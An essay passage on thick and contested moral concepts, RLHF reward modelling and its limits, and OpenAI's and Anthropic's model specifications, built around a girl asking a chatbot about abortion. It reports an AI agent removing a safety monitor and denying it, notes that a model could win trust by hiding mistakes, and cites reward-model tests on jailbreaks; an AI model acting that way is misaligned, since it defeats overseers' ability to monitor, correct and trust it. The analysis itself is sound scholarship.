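A developer who wants a chatbot to use thick concepts accurately assumes that the concepts are worth using. An older dispute over the word "rude" shows why that assumption isn't always safe.

Foot (1958) argued in *Moral Arguments* that an evaluation can follow from a plain fact. She was responding to Hare and other non-cognitivists, who held that a moral argument can always break down because each person decides which facts count for or against a moral conclusion. Behaviour is rude, she wrote, when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house or pushes another man out of the way. Anyone who admits that the behaviour did this cannot deny that it was rude. If he does, people will ask him what he would call rude. Suppose he says that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, though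 not because he thinks this offends anyone. He has then stopped talking about rudeness, rather than expressed an unusual opinion about it.

Hare replied to Foot using ethnic slurs as an example. If Foot's reasoning were sound, he argued, the fact that a man comes from Germany would commit everyone to calling him by the insulting word for Germans, and so to contempt for him. Most people avoid this by saying "German" instead. Slurs may work differently from thick terms, but the same argument can be made with "lewd". Suppose that every overt sexual display is lewd, and that whatever is lewd is in some way bad. Then anyone who admits that a dance was an overt sexual display has to condemn it. But many people admit that it was and still refuse to condemn it, without contradicting themselves.

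Foot rejected one argument made on her behalf, that refusing a word doesn't make it false. Both encyclopedias illustrate it with a shopper who hates the word "prune" and asks for dried plums, but still buys prunes. Foot wrote instead that a man may want nothing to do with the practice of praising and blaming people as polite or rude, and that arguments with him about rudeness "would not so much break down as never begin". She insisted only that anyone who does take up the question must accept its rules of evidence. That is compatible with Hare's main point, that people can know exactly how others use a concept and still have good reason not to use it themselves.

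Philosophers call a thick concept objectionable when the values it carries ought to be rejected. They disagree about which concepts are objectionable. Many people would include "chaste" and "lewd", atheists are likely to add "sinful" and "blasphemous", and a believer in unrestrained capitalism might add "selfish".

The girl who is considering an abortion might ask the chatbot whether she has been unchaste. Saying yes would condemn her, while saying no would clear her but still accept chastity as the standard she has to meet. The chatbot could instead explain what her church means by the word and ask whether she judges herself by it. To do this, it would need to know how people who use the word in earnest understand it, and also be able to discuss the word without accepting its standard. Training a chatbot to apply a community's thick concepts as accurately as possible would help with the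 first but perhaps not the second.

Blackburn thinks that nobody can criticize a thick concept from the outside unless its descriptive part can be separated from its evaluative part. His example is men who call grown women "cute" and admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. A critic of these men must be able to describe what they are responding to without sharing their admiration. But the critic may need only a rough description. "It has to do with looking childlike" is enough to start the criticism, even if it wouldn't predict every woman the men would call cute.

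### Concepts that people will go on disputing

A rule for "a Christian life" would face a further obstacle. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that disputes about the proper use of some concepts are endless but still genuine. He imagined a sport a little like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. All learned from the same admired team of the past, and each believes it is carrying on that team's way of playing. The old team combined all three, so its example can't show which matters most.

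Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and it must be open to change in unpredictable ways. People who use the concept must also know that others dispute their use of it, and must defend their use against those others. Gallie saw that a merely confused word could meet these five conditions, so he added two more. All the users must accept the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that competition among them sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

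Gallie's real examples include art, democracy and social justice, but he thought that religious ones such as "a Christian life" fitted best. One Christian might tell the girl that following Christ means protecting the weakest, and so continuing the pregnancy. Another might say that it means mercy, first of all towards a frightened girl. Both appeal to the same exemplar, and a developer who wrote either answer into the definition would be taking a side. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, writes that precision cures vagueness and analysis resolves confusion, but that imposing a single correct definition on a concept like this impoverishes it.

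The dispute is still more than a matter of taste. Gallie argued that people can feel the force of an argument that does not convert them, and that a waverer may reasonably change sides because of it. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would come to value rival uses as lasting criticism of their own. He also admitted that some might instead give up on persuasion and attack those who disagree. The rivalry is not always valuable, since it can hinder the achievement that everyone admires or cause too much harm.

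Not every thick concept is essentially contested in Gallie's sense. His first condition is that the concept credits people with an achievement, and "cruel" does not. "Tactful" perhaps does, but Gallie also requires an original model that everyone claims to follow, and tact has none. People may argue for years about whether a remark was cruel because they disagree about what the speaker intended.

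In *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, Väyrynen (2014) disputes the widespread belief that this kind of contest reveals something important about evaluation in particular. Gallie had argued that it does, but he supported one crucial step only by saying in a footnote that he suspected no purely descriptive concept would be complex, variously describable and open in the way he required. "Painful" is a possible counterexample, because people can also rank intensity and duration differently when they apply it. If having several dimensions is enough to sustain a disagreement about a concept, a long-running dispute doesn't prove that values are at stake. A developer would have to look at what the parties disagree about before deciding that a definition would wrong one of them.

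### Rules, examples and machines

McDowell drew his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Badea and Artus (2021) apply the same remarks to AI in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*. They argue that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A developer can add a second rule to explain the first, but the machine then has to interpret the second. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, a machine told to make people happy might work out that happy people smile, and paralyse everyone's face into a grin. A developer could forbid this, but the machine could still misread the instruction in other ways.

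Badea and Artus find the same problem in sport. American football players invented the flying wedge, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. It broke no rule, but the game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and left little room for skill and flair, which the rules had never mentioned. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have known how much they valued skill and flair until the wedge threatened them. Similarly, the writer of a rule against cruelty may be unable to list every value it should protect, because some may become apparent only when a machine violates them.

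Badea and Artus say that any rule is open to infinitely many interpretations, but this doesn't show how often a given system will settle on a bad one. People obey a sign that says "Keep off the grass" without wondering whether it applies to the gardener, because they know what such signs are for. A machine would need similar background knowledge. To supply it, Badea and Artus propose that developers give the machine broad values such as honesty, watch how it acts on them and correct it, rather than try to spell that knowledge out.

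Another proposal is to give the machine a goal that depends on people's reactions, such as being trusted by its trainers. The developer would not have to define trustworthiness, but the objection to proxies still applies, because a machine can also win trust by hiding its mistakes.

Another way to teach by example is to train a model on a very large number of examples. The best-known early attempt to teach moral judgement this way was Delphi, released in October 2021 by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, many of them at the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums, and crowdworkers supplied many of the judgements. Delphi's verdicts changed with the details of a situation. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to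 please your child as wrong. In the team's tests, human raters judged up to 92.1 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model without this training.

Members of the public soon found weaknesses in Delphi. It rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to automating moral judgements at all, partly because crowdworkers' judgements are not the same as what is right. Delphi's makers replied that they meant it to describe people's judgements, not to give advice. General-purpose chatbots have since overtaken Delphi. They can answer the same questions without a separate model for morality, give reasons, and ask for facts the user has left out.

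Systems like these seem to count against McDowell, since a program that has presumably never cared about anything can sort new cases fairly well. His defenders can reply that the people who wrote and labelled the examples knew why cruelty matters, and that the model learned their point of view along with their verdicts. Väyrynen could say that the model has merely found a complicated descriptive pattern. We can't tell from an accuracy score which explanation is right. We also can't tell whether the concepts were worth learning, because the score measures agreement with the people who did the judging, and a model can score well by classing dancing as lewd if they do.

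## What do preference rankings and reward scores leave out?

With RLHF, a developer who can't define tact or cruelty can still show people two answers and ask which they prefer. But training requires numbers, and turning people's choices into numbers loses some of what they cared about when they chose.

### From choices to a score

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common reward models use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a score, written r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

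P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one five points ahead wins more than 99 per cent. Adding 100 points to every score would not change these percentages.

A developer usually builds the reward model by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for each prompt and answer. The developer then trains the model to give scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. If there are only two answers, the best fit is the score gap at which the formula's probability of choosing A equals the share of annotators who chose A.

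Suppose ten annotators compare two replies to the Christian girl who asks about abortion. Reply A encourages her to make her own choice, and reply B helps her find wiser people to talk to. Suppose also that someone could measure, from 0 to 10, how much each annotator values each reply. Six annotators think both replies are decent and slightly prefer A. The other four think A abandons her and B is exactly what she needs.

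| Annotators | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 6 | 5 | A |
| Four | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average of all ten | 3.6 | 7.0 | |

A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in A's favour, even though B is worth almost twice as much on average. The gap would be the same with ten thousand annotators if they divided in the same way. Training can also increase A's advantage. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr). A chatbot that started out equally likely to give either reply would then give A 60 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 98 per cent when β is 10.

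The formula suits a single judge who wavers. If one person chose A six times out of ten, we could reasonably conclude that she thinks the replies are about equally good. But the data would look the same if 60% of people firmly preferred A and 40% firmly preferred B, even though none of them would think the replies were about equally good.

The example assumes that annotators always choose the reply they value more. If their choices varied as the formula predicts, the six would choose A only 73 per cent of the time, while the four would almost never choose it. B would then win about 56 per cent of the comparisons and score 0.25 points higher. Inconsistent choices can therefore reveal something about how strongly people feel, though the 0.25-point lead greatly understates the difference of 3.4 in average worth.

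Averaging can also mislead, because a 10 from one person may not mean the same as a 10 from another. The four may simply like extreme numbers. If the developer asked annotators how strongly they felt, those who wanted to get their way would learn to answer 10 and 0. Someone who distrusts such numbers could reasonably prefer to count how many annotators favor each option.

Even a complete and honest table of worth would leave out the reasons behind the numbers. One of the four might have given A nothing because she once had to make a similar decision alone. Another might think abortion is wrong and expect the wiser people to say so. A third might just have found the tone cold. A developer would probably want to treat these objections differently, but the table records the same number for all three.

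### What happens to disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is and what standard they applied. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

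Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, a reward model fitted to people's preferences ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. With two answers, this is the same as majority rule, but with three or more it can overrule a majority.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets a point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The ranking of two chatbot replies can likewise depend on which other replies the developer included.

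The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the three who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Annotators who knew how a developer would use their choices could misreport their preferences in the same way.

Whether the Borda count is a bad rule depends on the case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement, which may be one reason chatbots seem to give "the safe average". Many people would welcome such answers in a product used by people of every faith. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than averaging does. This hurts the poorer students, but it would also limit the influence of a few fanatics.

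A developer who has only comparisons can't tell which of these cases applies. Suppose the four annotators who chose B had valued it at 6 and A at 5. They would have made the same choices, but A would have the higher average, by 5.6 to 5.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method which learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average worth, even with unlimited data. They also show that the two rankings agree if, roughly, hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That might be true of typing errors or lapses of attention. It is less plausible for questions like the girl's, where people disagree because certain replies offend particular convictions.

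Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value a developer could lose in the worst case. They assume that people value answers differently, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person picks one answer over another. A parameter, here called k, measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If k is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first more than 99 per cent of the time. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison, there are populations for which no method achieves more than about 40 per cent of the best available average value.

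RLHF can do worse than that when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do. Its worst-case loss then grows exponentially with k, as does that of direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a way of answering that no other would beat in a head-to-head vote, and its worst case is about as good as any method's can be. These results are about populations chosen to make a method fail, so they don't show how much worth developers lose in practice. They show that a better method can recover some of the loss but not all of it.

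As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models were not given the standard used for each pair. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25 per cent of the jailbreaks. A model that produced ranges, and ranked answers by the low end of each range, did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

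A developer can therefore treat a wide range as a sign that annotators disagreed or were applying different standards, which a single score doesn't show. But the range doesn't show what they disagreed about. Both replies to the girl might get wide ranges, and a chatbot that always avoided wide ranges might give her a bland reply that no annotator objected to or found useful.

### The case against preferentism

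So far the problem has been that comparisons carry too little information about preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that perfect information about preferences would not be enough either. They use the name "preferentist" for a cluster of four claims, and think that most work on alignment assumes at least two of them:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences.
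2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and people should design and analyse AI systems on that basis.
3. An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Preferentism has some familiar problems as a description of how people choose. The wording of a choice affects what people pick, so a model that treats every departure from perfect rationality as random noise will be wrong about what they want. Some choices also have no best answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a secure country with no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, but that doesn't make them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary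 in the second country would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to rank one above the other or give them the same number. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments on choice under uncertainty in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

Their deeper objection is that preference is a thin concept. Knowing that someone prefers one option tells us only that she ranks it higher, not whether she likes it more, tends to choose it or judges it better overall. People usually construct their preferences from reasons, many of which involve thick concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. This matters most in new situations. Two annotators who chose reply A for different reasons could easily disagree about how to answer a boy who asks whether to leave his church, and their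 earlier choices would not help a developer predict how they would disagree.

If any sufficiently intelligent agent must maximise expected utility, an advanced AI will have to put every value on one scale, whether or not people do. The usual argument for this requirement is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose it has no preference between a career in medicine and one in music. It might swap a good medical job for a musical one, then swap that for a medical job slightly worse than the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. They add that many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximise exactly.

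I think this reply shows that gaps in an agent's preferences need not make it exploitable, but not that they are useful. An agent that plans ahead carefully enough may end up acting as though it had settled on a preference. Another of their objections doesn't depend on this dispute. Expected utility theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent and specifies how the agent should pursue them, but it doesn't specify which preferences are worth having, so a perfectly consistent agent could still be cruel.

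An AI that serves one person has to deal with changes in that person's preferences. When preferences change because the person has learned something, the AI can aim at what they would want if they knew more. But people's values can also change without anyone becoming better informed. Suppose a girl is deciding whether to have a child. She may come to care about motherhood in a way she cannot now imagine if she has the child, or just as much about the life she was free to lead if she doesn't. An AI that aims to satisfy her preferences needs to know which ones count, and neither future self is simply the better informed one. If the AI aimed to satisfy only her current preferences, changing them might also be easier than satisfying them.

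For an AI that serves many people, preferentists often appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that the people and the AI all maximise expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers whatever they all prefer. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare one person's utility with another's, and it doesn't apply to people whose preferences leave some options unranked.

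A developer's data may also record the wrong kind of preference. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this hardly shows that a chatbot should reproduce them. If most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, giving every annotator's rating equal weight will train the chatbot to treat the trope as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes give more weight to the people most at risk of harm, or give some people a veto.

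### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to aim instead at standards suited to an AI's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think the people a system affects should negotiate its standards, which would lead to many systems with different standards rather than one AI trying to satisfy all of humanity. In Li's hospital example, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference.

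Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already collects some evidence about shared standards as well as personal preferences. Developers often ask annotators which answer is more helpful or more truthful, rather than which they like, so the choices are evidence about a standard even if developers call them preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore don't want to abandon preference data. They think preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target. They also accept a single score for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

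The proposal works well where a role has settled rules, as driving does, but the role of a chatbot that strangers consult about abortion has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, does not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard, respects the person's values without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. These standards would rule out a chatbot that steered the girl towards either decision. But respect for her autonomy seems to favour reply A, while respect for her religious values might favour reply B. What a good assistant would do is therefore itself a thick question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say society will have to decide the standards.

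Changing the target also doesn't fix the data. If the ten annotators split six to four over which reply a good assistant would give, the fitted gap between the two reward scores is still 0.41.

### Impulses, reasons and social meaning

Edelman and colleagues, whose team includes Zhi-Xuan, make three complaints about using preferences to represent what people value.

Preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice, such as impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts work before family may be ambitious or afraid of what others would think, and her choices could be the same either way. This is a strong objection to learning from behaviour, as a social media platform does when it counts scrolling as a sign that users like what they see. It is weaker against RLHF, because an annotator who compares two answers for a stranger is not acting on a craving. But annotators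 can still be tired, hurried or swayed by a confident tone, and their choices don't show when this happened.

Another objection is that a ranking has no place for reasons. It can't record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after her health to be there for her children. The loss is greatest when groups disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's dignity. They could argue about this and perhaps change each other's minds. If a system records only that they rank free speech and moderation differently, the dispute looks like a difference in taste. A record of preferences would also show that a society stopped accepting slavery, but not that it had good reason to.

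Developers have begun to add reasons to reward scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. The critique might be that a reply was cold or ignored the girl's faith, and people could then dispute it. This only partly answers the complaint about missing reasons, because the model's critique may not match the annotators' reasons, and training can still reduce it to a number.

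The remaining complaint is that preference rankings and reward scores leave out social meaning. Applause shows appreciation, and in some places a bow shows respect. Economists can represent these acts by supposing that people enjoy clapping or gain something by bowing. Edelman and colleagues think this misses the point, because clapping in a concert hall is itself the act of showing appreciation. They also note that people often decide by asking what their role requires, or what would happen if everyone did the same. Someone who asks the second question may vote even while knowing that one vote is very unlikely to matter.

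As a preferentist could point out, a utility function can in principle depend on anything, including roles, promises and the meaning of a bow. Edelman and colleagues concede that preference models can represent social behaviour, but argue that the models would need impractically detailed descriptions of each situation to include the reasons for that behaviour as well. If a developer did write such descriptions, they would contain most of the information about values, leaving very little in the ranking.

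### Can developers correct people's preferences?

The best defence of preferences is that they can be improved before an AI is aligned to them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal in their behaviour are not enough for alignment. Economists and philosophers have proposed ignoring choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, "laundering" preferences by removing the effects of bias, or asking which preferences people want to have. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem’s problem*, argue that Gabriel dismissed idealised preferences too quickly, and describe an empirical method for estimating what idealised observers would prefer. *Position* (2026) rejects alignment to aggregated preferences and appeals instead to people's aspirations when they reflect on the AI they would want,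 such as one that is honest rather than validating.

This defence answers several of the objections. For example, it doesn't treat compulsive scrolling as a value.

Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as a correction, and that preferences alone can't settle this. Correcting a false belief about medical risk is fairly uncontroversial. But suppose the girl wants to continue the pregnancy partly because her pastor has talked to her about it every day for a week. A friend might call this pressure and want to discount its effect, while the pastor might call it guidance that helped her see the matter more clearly. To decide whether her preference needs laundering, the developer has to judge whether the pastor was caring or coercive, and these are thick concepts. The appeal to aspirations has the same difficulty, since people can disagree about when validating someone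 is dishonest.

A defender could let the girl decide which influences to discount. This seems fairer, but her choice may also reflect what the pastor told her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, with some more lasting or more abstract than others, and notes that it is unclear which layer should have authority. It adds that people partly form their preferences while talking to an AI. A chatbot that asks the girl what she really wants may therefore influence her answer, and measuring her satisfaction afterwards would not show whether the chatbot had respected her or changed what she wanted.

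The same difficulty arises even earlier, when a developer chooses which of the endless possible pairs of options to ask people to compare. To find out whether someone values integrity, a developer might ask about keeping a promise under pressure or telling a painful truth. Edelman and colleagues point out that choosing these questions already requires some understanding of integrity.

Their reply refutes the idea that preferences give developers a neutral way to avoid value judgements, but it doesn't show that informed preferences are a bad target. A defender of informed preferences can admit that the corrections rely on contested concepts, publish the list of corrections and argue for each one. Any rival method will also need to distinguish values from impulses, and its designers will have to defend where they draw the line.

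## Can written principles settle contested cases?

A developer who corrects people's preferences can at least publish and defend the corrections. Some AI companies now do something similar with long documents that describe how a model should behave in general. These specifications contain reasons, exceptions and examples that a reward score leaves out. Two of the best known are OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company rewrote on 29 October 2026, and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

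### From the document to the answer

A specification changes a model's answers only if the developer trains the model on it or shows it to the model. Anthropic now uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude models use it to write training material, such as conversations where the constitution is relevant and answers that fit it, and to rank possible answers.

One of OpenAI's methods is deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of that name. It works roughly like this:

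1. Engineers give a model a user's request together with the relevant policies, and the model reasons about the policies before it answers.
2. A second model, which can also read the policies, grades the results, and the engineers keep the good ones.
3. The engineers remove the policies from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them.
4. They then use reinforcement learning, with a grader that can read the policies supplying the reward.

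A model trained this way doesn't need the document in front of it when it answers. It has the user's message, any instructions from the app's developer, and any memories or files the product supplies, and it may recall a policy while reasoning about them. The final step brings back the old problem of relying on a thin measure, because the grader turns pages of reasons into a score and some of the document's influence on the model comes through that score.

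Training doesn't always make a model follow its written principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training may lag behind the latest version of the document, teach contrary behaviour by accident, or miss rare cases. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This was obviously dishonest, and a clearer document probably wouldn't have prevented it. But even a model that followed its specification perfectly could use it to answer a contested question only if the document contained an answer.

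### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI organises the new Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

- *Faithfulness to human intent* means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- *Harm minimization* means respecting firm safety limits and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
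- *Honesty and transparency* cover what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about.
- *Human agency* means helping people to understand their options, make their own decisions and act on them.
- *Care* means considering the situation of everyone affected, keeping to the social and professional norms that apply, and doing reliable work.

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, partly for a practical reason. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions don't address. A model that understands what people are trying to achieve can use that understanding to guide its actions in those situations.

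There is also a moral reason, which OpenAI gave in March 2026, before the rewrite. It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If it trained models to obey only instructions that seemed good for society, it would be making moral judgments on behalf of a very large number of people.

Being faithful to a user's instructions can mean not following them literally. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model may follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval, which fails people in cases they didn't foresee. Or it may privately decide what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user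 reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

This target falls between intentions and informed preferences on Gabriel's list. The model may guess what a better-informed user would want and suggest it, but it may act on the guess only after the user adopts it. This is a form of intent alignment, which aims for an AI that tries to do what its principal wants.

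The principal can be OpenAI, a developer or a user. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within whatever the developers allow, an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. Neither developers nor users can override OpenAI's hard rules, so the model should refuse to help with a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. Some, such as tone, can change with what the model infers from a conversation. Objectivity and truthfulness are firmer defaults, and under the March account, only an explicit instruction can change them.

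This matters most for contested moral and political topics. The model should approach questions objectively by default. A user or developer can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. An earlier version had the same aim. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted politically or culturally sensitive questions to be answered thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

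A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", governs what a model does with memories, past conversations and files. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out its main rules. The model shouldn't use information merely because it has it, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and ask when something is unclear or sensitive. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Information that belongs in one setting may be out of place in another. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues.

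These rules are thick in Ryle and Geertz's sense. The same sentence about a pregnancy can be considerate in a private reply and a betrayal in an email to the office, so the model has to distinguish between the two settings. The document has become thinner in another respect. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI removed passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and he objects to its description of the change as retiring style guidance because he doesn't consider loving humanity a style.

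### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. The 2026 document mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand these reasons, and that good judgement in new situations requires them to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

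Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) describes trade-offs between giving a model clear rules and relying on its judgement. Rules are more transparent and predictable, violations are easier to spot, and it is harder to talk a model out of a rule than out of a judgement. But rule-writers can't foresee everything, and a rule applied rigidly can defeat its own purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps absolute rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few dangers such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. For nearly everything else, it prefers to cultivate values and judgement.

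Anthropic's less familiar reason is about how training generalises. The Decoder reports its example, the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. This is a prediction about training rather than a moral claim, so experiments could refute it. If it is true, a bad rule also makes the model behave worse in situations well outside those the rule covers.

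Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't define "good" or "ethical", but uses the words in their ordinary sense and leaves open whether there are objective moral truths behind them. The company wants Claude to treat moral questions somewhat as a careful person treats open questions in science, taking intuitions seriously as evidence and staying uncertain where the arguments are unresolved. Anthropic also cares more about Claude handling real situations well than about its ability to theorise about ethics.

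On questions that divide the public, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side and usually keeps personal opinions private. Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. It can decline to give its own view while admitting that it has one. But Anthropic doesn't want false balance, so when the evidence is clear, Claude should say plainly what it shows.

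Mowshowitz says OpenAI relies more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character, and he thinks the October rewrite widened the difference. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also asks its models to use judgement and Anthropic also sets some rules. But an OpenAI model that is unsure what to do should start from what the people it works for want, while Claude has more room to consider what a good person in its position would do.

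### The girl's question under both documents

Suppose the Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT and then Claude what she should do. Neither product has special instructions from a developer.

Both documents rule out lying to her about medical risks, telling her what the chatbot guesses she hopes to hear, and campaigning for one decision. OpenAI's objectivity default and Anthropic's professional reticence also rule out gently steering her towards one side. "Helpful and harmless" didn't clearly exclude that, because people on that side could call the steering helpful.

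The word "Christian" is harder for OpenAI's model. Faithfulness to intent is a reason to read it as a clue that she wants her faith to count in the answer. But under the objectivity default, the model should not assume that she wants a religious perspective just because she would probably welcome one. A sensible reading is that the model should discuss what her faith might mean for the decision without adopting any church's conclusion. If she wrote "answer as my pastor would", it could do that too. Most careful readers would probably reach a similar reading, though they have to work it out themselves.

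The rules on context settle some further points. Suppose she told ChatGPT months ago that her father threw her sister out of the house for getting pregnant. That is a reason not to suggest that she tell her family first. The model could use this information, while checking that it still applies, but should leave it out of a message to her teacher about a missed class.

The Americans whom Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the chatbot should encourage her to make her own choice or help her find wiser people to talk to. Neither document settles this. OpenAI's value of human agency means strengthening her ability to understand, choose and act, and either reply could do that. Care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, but much of the dispute over abortion is about whether a fetus is one of them.

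Anthropic leans slightly towards the second reply. It wants Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. But Anthropic also warns against always recommending professional help, which counts against automatically sending her elsewhere. Claude has to judge whether this girl, given the people around her, needs someone wiser or some time alone with the decision, and Anthropic would say that this should be left to Claude's judgment.

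The answer may change again if she asks through an app that her church built. Both companies let developers have the model adopt a perspective, so the same model could present the church's teaching. But Anthropic doesn't let developers turn Claude against a user's basic interests, and Claude should still give her safety information if her life is at risk. OpenAI's promise never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT.

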